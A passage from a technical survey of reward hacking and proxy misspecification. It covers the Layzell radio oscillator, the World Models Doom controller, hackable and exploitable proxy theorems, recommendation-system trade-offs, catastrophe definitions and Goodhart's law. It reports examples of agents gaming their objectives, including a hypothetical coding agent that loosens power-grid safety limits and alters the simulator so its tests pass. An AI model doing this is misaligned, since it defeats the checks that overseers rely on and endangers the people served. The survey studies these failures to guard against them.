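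A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score for oscillation alone gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise, which was in effect a shaping reward. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the fitness function was

$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big)$$

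Here $a$ is the strength (amplitude) of the output and $f$ is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples. The lowest and highest frequencies among those samples are $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and $k$ is a constant. The fraction equals 1 when the frequency is steady, and the bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. At 60 Hz or below, only the strength counted, because 50 Hz hum from the British mains supply could otherwise have been mistaken for oscillation.

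Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The radio signal was steady for the 2 milliseconds it took to collect the 20 samples. The fitness function measured the signal at the output but did not test whether the circuit had generated it. Layzell had foreseen and excluded mains hum, but not radio signals.

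### A wrong score or a wrong world

A tall, rigid creature would fall over in the real world too, so Sims's physics was adequate there and his score was wrong. With the twitching swimmers, the score was right, because he did want fast swimming, but the simulated world was wrong. The formula for expected return, which multiplies rewards by visit counts, separates the two. A wrong score is an error in $R$. A wrong world leaves $R$ alone and changes the visit counts, because the simulator determines what follows each action:

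$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\big(F^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}(s,a) - F^{\pi}_{\text{real}}(s,a)\big)$$

An error in the environment can be hard to tell apart from an error in the reward. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned to command troops in the war game StarCraft II. The agents left the area in which they had control, and the game's own fairly competent program took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed the environment by changing what happened at the boundary. If they had penalised the agents for leaving instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the case as a faulty reward. Layzell's radio is just as ambiguous, since he could have shielded the circuit from radio waves or written a score that checked where the signal came from.

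Sometimes the same software simulates the physics and scores the designs. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their model of the forces between atoms served as the fitness function. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched the model, the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

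### Whether simulator bugs matter outside simulators

Krakovna and colleagues argue that many of these cases matter even though the real world has no simulator bugs, because the underlying fault is a false assumption about the environment. In their example, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Someone who sets an agent to optimise real traffic might similarly assume, probably without thinking about it, that the routing system has no software bugs or security holes.

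The objection is partly right. A trick that depends on bad arithmetic stops working outside the simulator. A twitching swimmer would get nowhere in a real pool, so a simple test would reveal the problem, though Feldt's braking software would need a more careful one. But a trick that exploits a false assumption about real equipment still works on that equipment.

Experiments with hardware support the reply. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. It worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of the laboratory. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because those parts affected the rest electromagnetically. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and some of his earlier circuits worked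 only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them. Engineers usually simplify by treating a circuit as separate from its surroundings, but nothing in the evolutionary search enforced that separation.

### An agent that trained inside a learned game

People wrote the simulators above, but a program can also learn one, called a world model, from experience. An agent can then practise in the world model instead of the real environment, which may be slow or expensive. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built one for a scenario in the video game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The reward was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100.

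They first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current frame's numbers and the player's action. A small controller then practised only in the game simulated by the second network. An evolutionary algorithm chose the controller's 1,088 parameters to make it survive as long as possible.

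In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. This doesn't happen in Doom itself, but the second network had learned only an approximation of the game. The search led the controller into situations unlike those in the recordings, and there the network's predictions were wrong. The controller could also read the network's internal state, as if a player could read the game engine's memory.

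Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder by adding randomness to the predictions, through a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
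| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect practice scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired whatever the controller did, so its play contributed little to its high score. The best temperature made the learned game harder than the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it only by testing in the real game, since choosing by practice score alone would have selected the worst controller.

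### When a wrong model reverses a ranking

A more accurate model should help, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some risk remains unless the model ranks policies exactly as the real world does. Let $J_{\text{real}}$ be the expected return in the real world and $J_{\text{model}}$ the expected return in the model, with the same reward in both. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

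$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

An agent that chose between these two by practising in the model would pick the worse one.

One might hope for a model that is merely coarse, so that it treats some unequal policies as equal but never reverses a ranking. The main theorem rules this out under three conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, every state is reachable, and there are at least two actions.
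- Neither the real world nor the model makes all the policies equally good.
- The available policies include a small region, meaning some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with all slight adjustments of those probabilities.

Under these conditions, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the available policies exactly as they rank in the real world. Keeping only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid the problem.

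The proof considers slight adjustments to a policy. If one raises the real return but lowers the return in the model, then small steps in that direction and the opposite one give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If no adjustment in the region does this, the two returns always rise and fall together there. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, and such functions are regular enough that agreement in a small region extends to all policies. The proof also covers pairs of reward functions, for which Skalse and colleagues had already proved a similar theorem.

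The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but training may never lead to it, and the difference in return may be tiny. So the paper also defines a weaker property, which ignores a reversal unless both differences exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Whether a model has this property depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until it falls into a pit that it can't leave. The left side of its path is safe, and each step on the right carries a 1 per cent risk of falling. The agent's model has the two sides reversed, so the agent walks on the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left is worth 10 and the right about 9.2, so the agent loses about 8 per cent of its return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the left is worth 100 and the right about 50, so the same error in the model loses the agent half its return.

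This example is the worst case for its size of error. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what follows any action in any state, measured as the most by which it can misjudge the chance of any set of next states. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, no reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

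The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. An error of 1 per cent allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01 per cent allows 101, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model 100 times as accurate.

The guarantee is hard to use with a model like the one for Doom, even apart from the requirement of finitely many states. Since $\delta$ is the largest error anywhere, a single badly predicted situation can push it close to 1, which leaves a safe horizon of about two steps. Random play also leaves much of a difficult game unexplored. For such games, Ha and Schmidhuber propose letting the trained controller play the real game, adding the recorded play to the model's training data, and repeating the process, so that the model improves in the situations the controller reaches.

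## Which proxy rewards are safe to optimise

The theorem about exploitable world models extends an earlier one about rewards by Skalse and colleagues, who asked when a proxy that differs from the true reward is safe to optimise. Some wrong proxies do no harm in a given experiment, as Pan and colleagues found with four of the nine they tested. But longer training or a better algorithm may lead to different policies, and nobody can reliably predict which ones. Skalse and colleagues therefore looked for a guarantee that holds however the agent is trained.

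### Hackable pairs

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy $\pi$ in the set to another policy $\pi'$ never raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. An unhackable proxy may still give the same return to two policies whose true returns differ. A reward that gives every policy the same return is therefore unhackable with any other reward, but it offers no guidance.

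Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of rooms to clean, and its return is the total value of those rooms. Suppose each room is worth 1, so the true values are [1, 1, 1].

The proxy [1, 0, 0] rewards only cleaning the attic and is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone has a proxy return of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a return of 0, even though it leaves two rooms clean instead of one.

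The proxy [1, 1, 0] omits only the kitchen, and it is unhackable. A choice of rooms with a higher proxy return than another must include more of the two rooms the proxy counts, the attic and bedroom. The other choice can make up for this only by including the kitchen, which is worth 1, so its true return can at most be equal.

Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as all of them together matter no more than any one thing that the proxy includes. Rounding can be safe for a similar reason. If the true values are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it values the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen when they are actually worth less. The designer may know the kitchen's true value only roughly.

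### Policies that involve chance

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable only because this robot either cleans a room or does not. Policies in reinforcement learning usually assign probabilities to actions. Suppose that one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, and another always cleans the kitchen and nothing else. The first policy has a higher proxy return than the second (0.5 versus 0) but a lower true return (0.5 versus 1), so the pair of rewards is hackable when such policies are allowed.

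Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions by chance), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of the rewards is constant. The theorem requires finite numbers of states and actions, but it holds regardless of how actions change the environment.

The proof relies on the formula that expresses expected return as rewards multiplied by visit counts. If switching policies changes the visit counts by $d$, it changes the proxy return by $R_{\text{proxy}} \cdot d$ and the true return by $R_{\text{true}} \cdot d$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. One can treat each reward as an arrow in the space of visit counts. First remove from each arrow any part that adds the same amount to every policy's return, since it cannot affect the ranking. (Potential-based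 shaping changes only this part.) If nothing remains, the reward is constant. Otherwise scale the remainder to length 1, and call the two results $p$ for the proxy and $t$ for the true reward. Now change the visit counts in the direction $d = p - t$:

$$p \cdot d = 1 - p \cdot t \qquad\qquad t \cdot d = p \cdot t - 1$$

Two different arrows of length 1 always have a product $p \cdot t$ below 1, so the change raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the change is small enough and the starting policy gives every action some probability, some policy has exactly the new visit counts. Such a change is impossible only when $p = t$, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

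For the cleaning robot with the proxy [1, 1, 0], a small step in this direction means cleaning the attic and the bedroom each 1.3 percentage points more often and the kitchen 5.8 points less often. The proxy return rises by 0.026 and the true return falls by 0.032.

As with world models, restricting the choice to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because both sets still leave room to adjust a policy slightly in every direction.

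### A bad exchange that training may never make

A reward for washing dishes ranks some policies differently from a reward for everything people care about, so the two are hackable. Skalse and colleagues therefore doubt that a reward can specify a narrow task without risking behaviour that conflicts with broader values.

However, Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One reason is that the definition treats the two rewards symmetrically. A robot that neglected the dishes and solved climate change would have a low proxy return and a very high true return, and that policy's existence is enough to make the rewards hackable. But a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find it. They worry more about simple policies with low proxy return and high true return. An agent may find these early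 in training, so that people come to trust the proxy before further training makes the behaviour worse.

The definition also doesn't depend on the size of the loss. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], the most the robot can lose as its proxy return rises is a clean kitchen, which is worth 1. If training succeeds completely, the robot always cleans the attic and bedroom, so it gets at least 2 of the 3 available points. Many designers would accept that proxy even though it is hackable.

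The assumption of finitely many states and actions is easy to satisfy, since a language model with a limited context chooses from a finite vocabulary. The assumption about the set of policies is harder to satisfy. Specifying an arbitrary policy requires a separate set of probabilities for every state. A language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, so it can represent only some policies, and not every small change to those policies. The theorem does not apply to such a set. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a set on which a useful unhackable proxy exists and another on which their proxy fails, but they have no general rule for telling which sets are which. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety, but does not prove that any particular network will find a harmful policy.

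### When the agent has a finite choice

Skalse and colleagues also studied finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. They proved that, for any such set, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

Gradually changing the true reward into its exact opposite produces an unhackable proxy along the way. The full change reverses every strict ranking of two policies, but returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse. At the first tie, the reward no longer distinguishes some policies it used to rank, but it has not reversed any ranking, so it is unhackable with respect to the true reward. The only requirement is to avoid rewards that make all the policies tie at once.

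*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the original theorem needs a stronger condition than two policies with different visit counts. If the set contains exactly two policies, another reward can only keep their ranking (equivalent), reverse it (hackable) or make them tie (constant). The same problem arises with more than two policies if their visit counts all lie on a single line. For example, suppose three policies differ only in whether they clean one room never, half the time or always. Any reward then rises with the amount of cleaning, falls with it or stays the same. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts do not all lie on one line, a condition that is easy to meet in practice.

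Even so, the theorem guarantees a designer very little. The proxy may differ from the true reward only by a single tie between policies, and the designer cannot always choose which policies tie. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. For one ranking of the four, a reward can make the two worst policies tie and keep the others in order, but no reward can do the same for the middle two. To know which simplifications are safe, the designer would have to know a good deal about the true ranking, which would reduce the need for a proxy.

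### Leaving out things that compete for resources

If a proxy is hackable, a bad exchange exists. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an optimiser must eventually make one. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point an attribute can increase only if another decreases. A robot changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it without limit.

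In one application of the model, the designer of a content recommendation service cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer uses a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement.

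Suppose that the service starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, and that nothing can fall below 0. The squares add up to 80, which leaves some spare capacity. If the system keeps the two numbers in each pair equal, optimising the proxy takes it through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
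| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses the spare capacity, and everyone benefits. It then sacrifices diversity and well-being to increase revenue and engagement, which is worthwhile until all four are equal. After that, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh the gains in revenue and engagement, and the service ends up worse than it was at the start.

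In this example the loss is limited, because diversity and well-being stop at zero. A simpler example shows how utility can become arbitrarily low. Let $x$ be an attribute that the proxy counts and $y$ one that it omits, with

$$U = (1 - 2^{-x}) + (1 - 2^{-y}) \quad\text{and}\quad x + y \le 10$$

At $x = y = 5$, the utility is about 1.94. At $x = 20$ and $y = -10$, it is about −1,022. The extra 15 units of $x$ add almost nothing, while each unit lost from $y$ lowers the utility more than the one before. If the utility were $x + y$, the same exchange would leave it unchanged, because each unit gained in $x$ would make up for one lost from $y$.

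Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy will push utility below any chosen level. For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, so moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The theorem also assumes that an omitted attribute can fall low enough and that the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but it does not depend on the algorithm. The condition on states holds, for instance, when attributes contribute additively to utility and to resource use, each unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum of resources, and further units add less and less utility relative to the resources they use.

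Russell's omitted variables go to extremes for the same reason, but the new theorem also gives the conditions under which the extreme is disastrous. Recommendation systems plausibly meet part of the condition, since posts compete for the same screen space. However, the model assumes that reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. On a real service, unhappy users may leave, reducing advertising revenue, so some of the damage would lower the proxy itself. The theorem also requires the optimiser to keep moving towards the highest possible proxy, whereas companies can stop or change their systems. Where neither limit applies, the theorem is a much stronger warning than hackability, because it describes where optimisation ends and not only what could happen on the way.

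### Changing the proxy along the way

One remedy in the model is to forbid the robot from changing anything that the proxy leaves out. Any gain in a suitable proxy then also improves the intended outcome. But the robot would have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This does not help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it counts, so the safest response is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so helps it raise the proxy.

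With an efficient robot, the person should choose a proxy that covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Sensitivity is the amount of utility that a small increase in an attribute adds, divided by the resources that the increase uses:

$$\text{sensitivity of } s_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Here $C$ measures the resources in use. For the recommendation service, $C$ is the sum of the squared attributes minus 100, so the sensitivity of an attribute is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.25 and well-being only 0.08, so the person should use the proxy that counts revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the robot should stop. If it continues until revenue and engagement are at 6 and diversity and well-being are at 3.7, well-being is more sensitive than revenue, and the person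 should switch to a proxy that counts diversity and well-being.

Such a proxy is reliable only close to the state the person chose it for. By updating the proxy repeatedly, the person can keep improving the state, as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the person's reactions and does not obstruct the updates. If the robot also leaves every attribute outside the proxy unchanged, a proxy that always covers the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes leads to the best possible state, given some standard assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$.

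These conditions are close to Wiener's conditions for interfering with a machine in time. They also bring back the original difficulty. The designer left well-being out of the proxy because it was so hard to measure, but must now know when it has become more important than revenue. That may be easier than writing down a complete utility function, since a person can notice that a community is deteriorating without being able to measure its well-being. But the guarantee depends on the person noticing soon enough.

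### How much a safe objective must specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that, for a sufficiently capable agent, writing one objective in advance with enough detail to rule out disaster would take a prohibitive amount of information. The paper is about consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes without regard to how the agent produced them. People want such objectives because they can then reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it themselves.

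To separate catastrophes from ordinary failures, they define two baselines:

- Contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there.
- Primordial value is the best expected result when a highly capable agent, which knows the environment, maximises a reward function chosen without such information. A robot might rearrange the world to produce whatever camera images an untrained network happened to score highly.

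Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be far lower, because the agent would use all its competence to pursue an arbitrary goal. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call expected performance below it catastrophic. In one of their examples, a power company rewards a coding agent for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get its changes accepted.

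Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. In their simplest version, each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Let $q$ be the fraction of outcomes that are safe, $v$ the probability with which the agent must end up at a safe one, and $a$ the fraction of outcomes that turn out to be attainable. Then

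$$\text{bits required} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{a}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

The factor $1/a$ arises because the designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose only one outcome in a million will be. We can then picture the outcomes divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward. Since any group might be the attainable one, the outcome with the highest proxy reward has to be safe in most of them. The expression in square brackets is the average information this requires per group.

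The result can be large or modest, depending on the numbers. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the agent must reach a safe one 90 per cent of the time, each group requires about 8.5 bits. Developers can easily supply the 8.5 million bits needed for a million groups, which is about a megabyte, or roughly the text of a long novel.

Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers. An outcome for a coding agent is an entire history of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the plan might have to list millions or billions of them. But the bound measures the information needed to single out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. For singling one out to take a terabyte, fewer than one history in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ would have to be safe. This could be true of raw histories, since almost all possible sequences of symbols are gibberish.

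The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one history is terrible reveals nothing about another that differs by a single character. But learned rewards are useful because they generalise from one case to similar ones, so Marklund and colleagues proved a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters and all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. They argue that the number of entries in the plan may remain just as large, which is true if all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable or unattainable together. However, the difficulty of each entry now depends on the fraction of clusters that are safe, which could be much larger than the fraction of raw histories that are safe. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system, so the theorem shows what would make a safe objective hard to achieve but not how hard it would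 be.

A further assumption is that what the designer wants is independent of what the environment makes attainable, but people's preferences have partly adapted to the world they live in. Another is that the agent knows the environment and chooses the best possible policy for the proxy, which no trained system does in a complicated environment.

### Limiting capability by the right amount

Under the same theory, a designer with little information can still get some benefit from a less capable agent. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They start from a distribution $P_0$ that is spread evenly over the best uninformed policies, and let the agent shift it towards policies with high proxy return. The agent chooses the distribution $P$ that maximises

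$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$. The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by $e^{\lambda J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

For example, suppose that half of the policies are useful and have a proxy return and a true return of 1. Nearly all the others do nothing and have returns of 0. One policy in a million has a proxy return of 3 but a true return of −1,000. The averages then change as follows:

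| Optimisation pressure λ | Average proxy return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.99 | −4.8 |
| 5 | 1.08 | −41 |

Moderate pressure mostly moves probability from useless policies to useful ones, because the disastrous policy is so rare initially. Its probability is still only about 1 in 10,000 at $\lambda = 2$, but rises to about 4 per cent by $\lambda = 5$. The average proxy return rises smoothly throughout, so a designer who looked only at the proxy would not know where to stop.

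Goldilocks' Law guarantees that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ do better than the contemporary value. It assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and some chance that policies which look equally good in advance turn out to differ. The proxy a designer has may not be one that does better, and the gain may be tiny. The theorem also gives no way to find the right $\lambda$ without checking the true reward.

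Developers of language models already apply versions of this limit when they keep a model close to its pretrained state during reinforcement learning or stop training early. They then usually deploy the model with fixed parameters, so it no longer explicitly optimises the training objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such models are safe, so their theorem about a perfect optimiser does not settle whether most AI systems in use are safe.

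### How bad is a catastrophe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later replaced both baselines in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). They had come to think it was a mistake to use an agent with an unrelated goal as a baseline, because this builds into the definition a prediction about whether such an agent would cause a catastrophe, which depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. The other baseline, an uninformed policy, is not always harmless, since even random actions could do great damage in some environments.

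The upper reference point is now the baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$, which is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. The lower one is the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences. To choose such a sequence, the definition takes the probability distribution that the shortest computer program can describe, on condition that the sequence is independent of the true reward. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

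$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline and has a degree close to 0. An agent that undoes everything people have built has a degree of 1.

Marklund and colleagues calculated the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid in which a person has been moving towards a good square, sometimes coming closer to a bad one on the way. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from the person's further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, so performance below 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

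The paper also discusses Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks, because a bad position on a grid is hardly a catastrophe. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. A very short program could erase it by filling the world with random blocks or empty air. Such a program is very unlikely to produce the city the player would hate most, such as one full of giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above the value a malicious agent could bring about. This matches the fear that an AI system would destroy things as a side effect of pursuing something else.

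Under the new definition, whether an agent with a wrong objective causes a catastrophe has to be proved or tested. This is an improvement, although the paper does not supply the proof. The definition also measures performance by its expected value, so an agent with a 1 per cent chance of reducing the world to its orthogonal value and a 99 per cent chance of leaving the baseline unchanged has a degree of only 0.01. An agent that is certain to destroy a hundredth of what people have built has the same degree.

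## What happens as optimisation gets stronger

When an agent trains on an imperfect proxy, the true reward often rises at first, then falls. In an earlier example, the fall came from a one-in-a-million policy whose true return was −1,000. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example without such an extreme option, in which a language model chooses among three answers to a prompt. The true value of an answer is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy is 60 per cent true value and 40 per cent a spurious feature that the training data happened to favour.

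| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly scores A well above B, but it scores C, the worst answer, slightly above A. The model rarely gives C at the start, so the proxy and the true value correlate at about 0.88. Someone who checked the proxy by reading 50 of the model's answers would have a 36 per cent chance of never seeing C.

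Training then reweights the answers as in the earlier example, multiplying each starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure.

| Pressure β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average proxy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.82 |
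| 30 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

A's proxy score is 0.14 higher than B's, but C's is only 0.02 higher than A's. By $\beta = 30$, the ratio of A to B has grown by a factor of 67, and the ratio of C to A by a factor of only 1.8. Early training therefore mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B is gone, the proxy can rise only if C replaces A. Between $\beta = 30$ and $\beta = 200$, the average proxy rises by 0.014 and the average true value falls by 0.31.

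The turning point follows from a short calculation. Differentiating the average true value with respect to $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[\text{true}] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\beta}(\text{proxy},\, \text{true})$$

The right side is the covariance of the two values among the answers the model gives at pressure $\beta$. It starts positive and becomes negative near $\beta = 29$. The correlation of 0.88 describes the model before training, and training changes which answers the model gives.

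If C had a proxy reward of 0.61 instead of 0.64, stronger optimisation would lead to A, and the average true value would approach 0.9 rather than fall.

### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal:

- Regressional. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get some tall players who play badly.
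- Extremal. The measure tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not at extreme values. An instrument that reads too low in very strong winds is a poor guide to storm damage.
- Causal. Intervening changes or bypasses whatever connected the measure to the goal. A teacher who alters the grades has not taught the pupils anything.
- Adversarial. Other agents respond to the measure with goals of their own. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

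These mechanisms often occur together. Answer C is mainly an extremal case, because the proxy works for common answers and fails for a rare one. A reward that favours long answers can be a causal case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer, so padding an answer would not improve it.

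Regressional error affects every inexact measure, but it can be fairly mild. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. A candidate who scores 10 points above average on the measure is then expected to be 5 points above average on the goal. Higher-scoring candidates are still better on average, though by less than their scores suggest. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change abruptly outside the observed range.

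### When large errors are common

The reassuring result for regressional error depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers other distributions. It writes the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

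Suppose $V$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an answer has a proxy score of 10. It might be a very good answer with a moderate error ($V = 5$, $X = 5$) or an average answer with a huge error ($V = 0$, $X = 10$). If the errors follow the same normal distribution, the very good answer is about 72 billion times as likely as the average one.

Now suppose the probability density of a large error $x$ is proportional to $1/x^4$. An error of 10 is then only 16 times as rare as an error of 5, while a true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times as rare as a true value of 0. An average answer with an error of 10 is therefore about 17,000 times as likely as a very good answer with an error of 5.

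Kwa and colleagues studied what happens to the average true value when someone keeps only answers above a proxy threshold and raises that threshold without limit. Assuming that the true value and the error are independent, they proved that the average also rises without limit if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper bound. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently thinner tail, the average returns to its level before any selection, given a mild regularity condition. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives an even worse result for power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal, a negative correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top scores.

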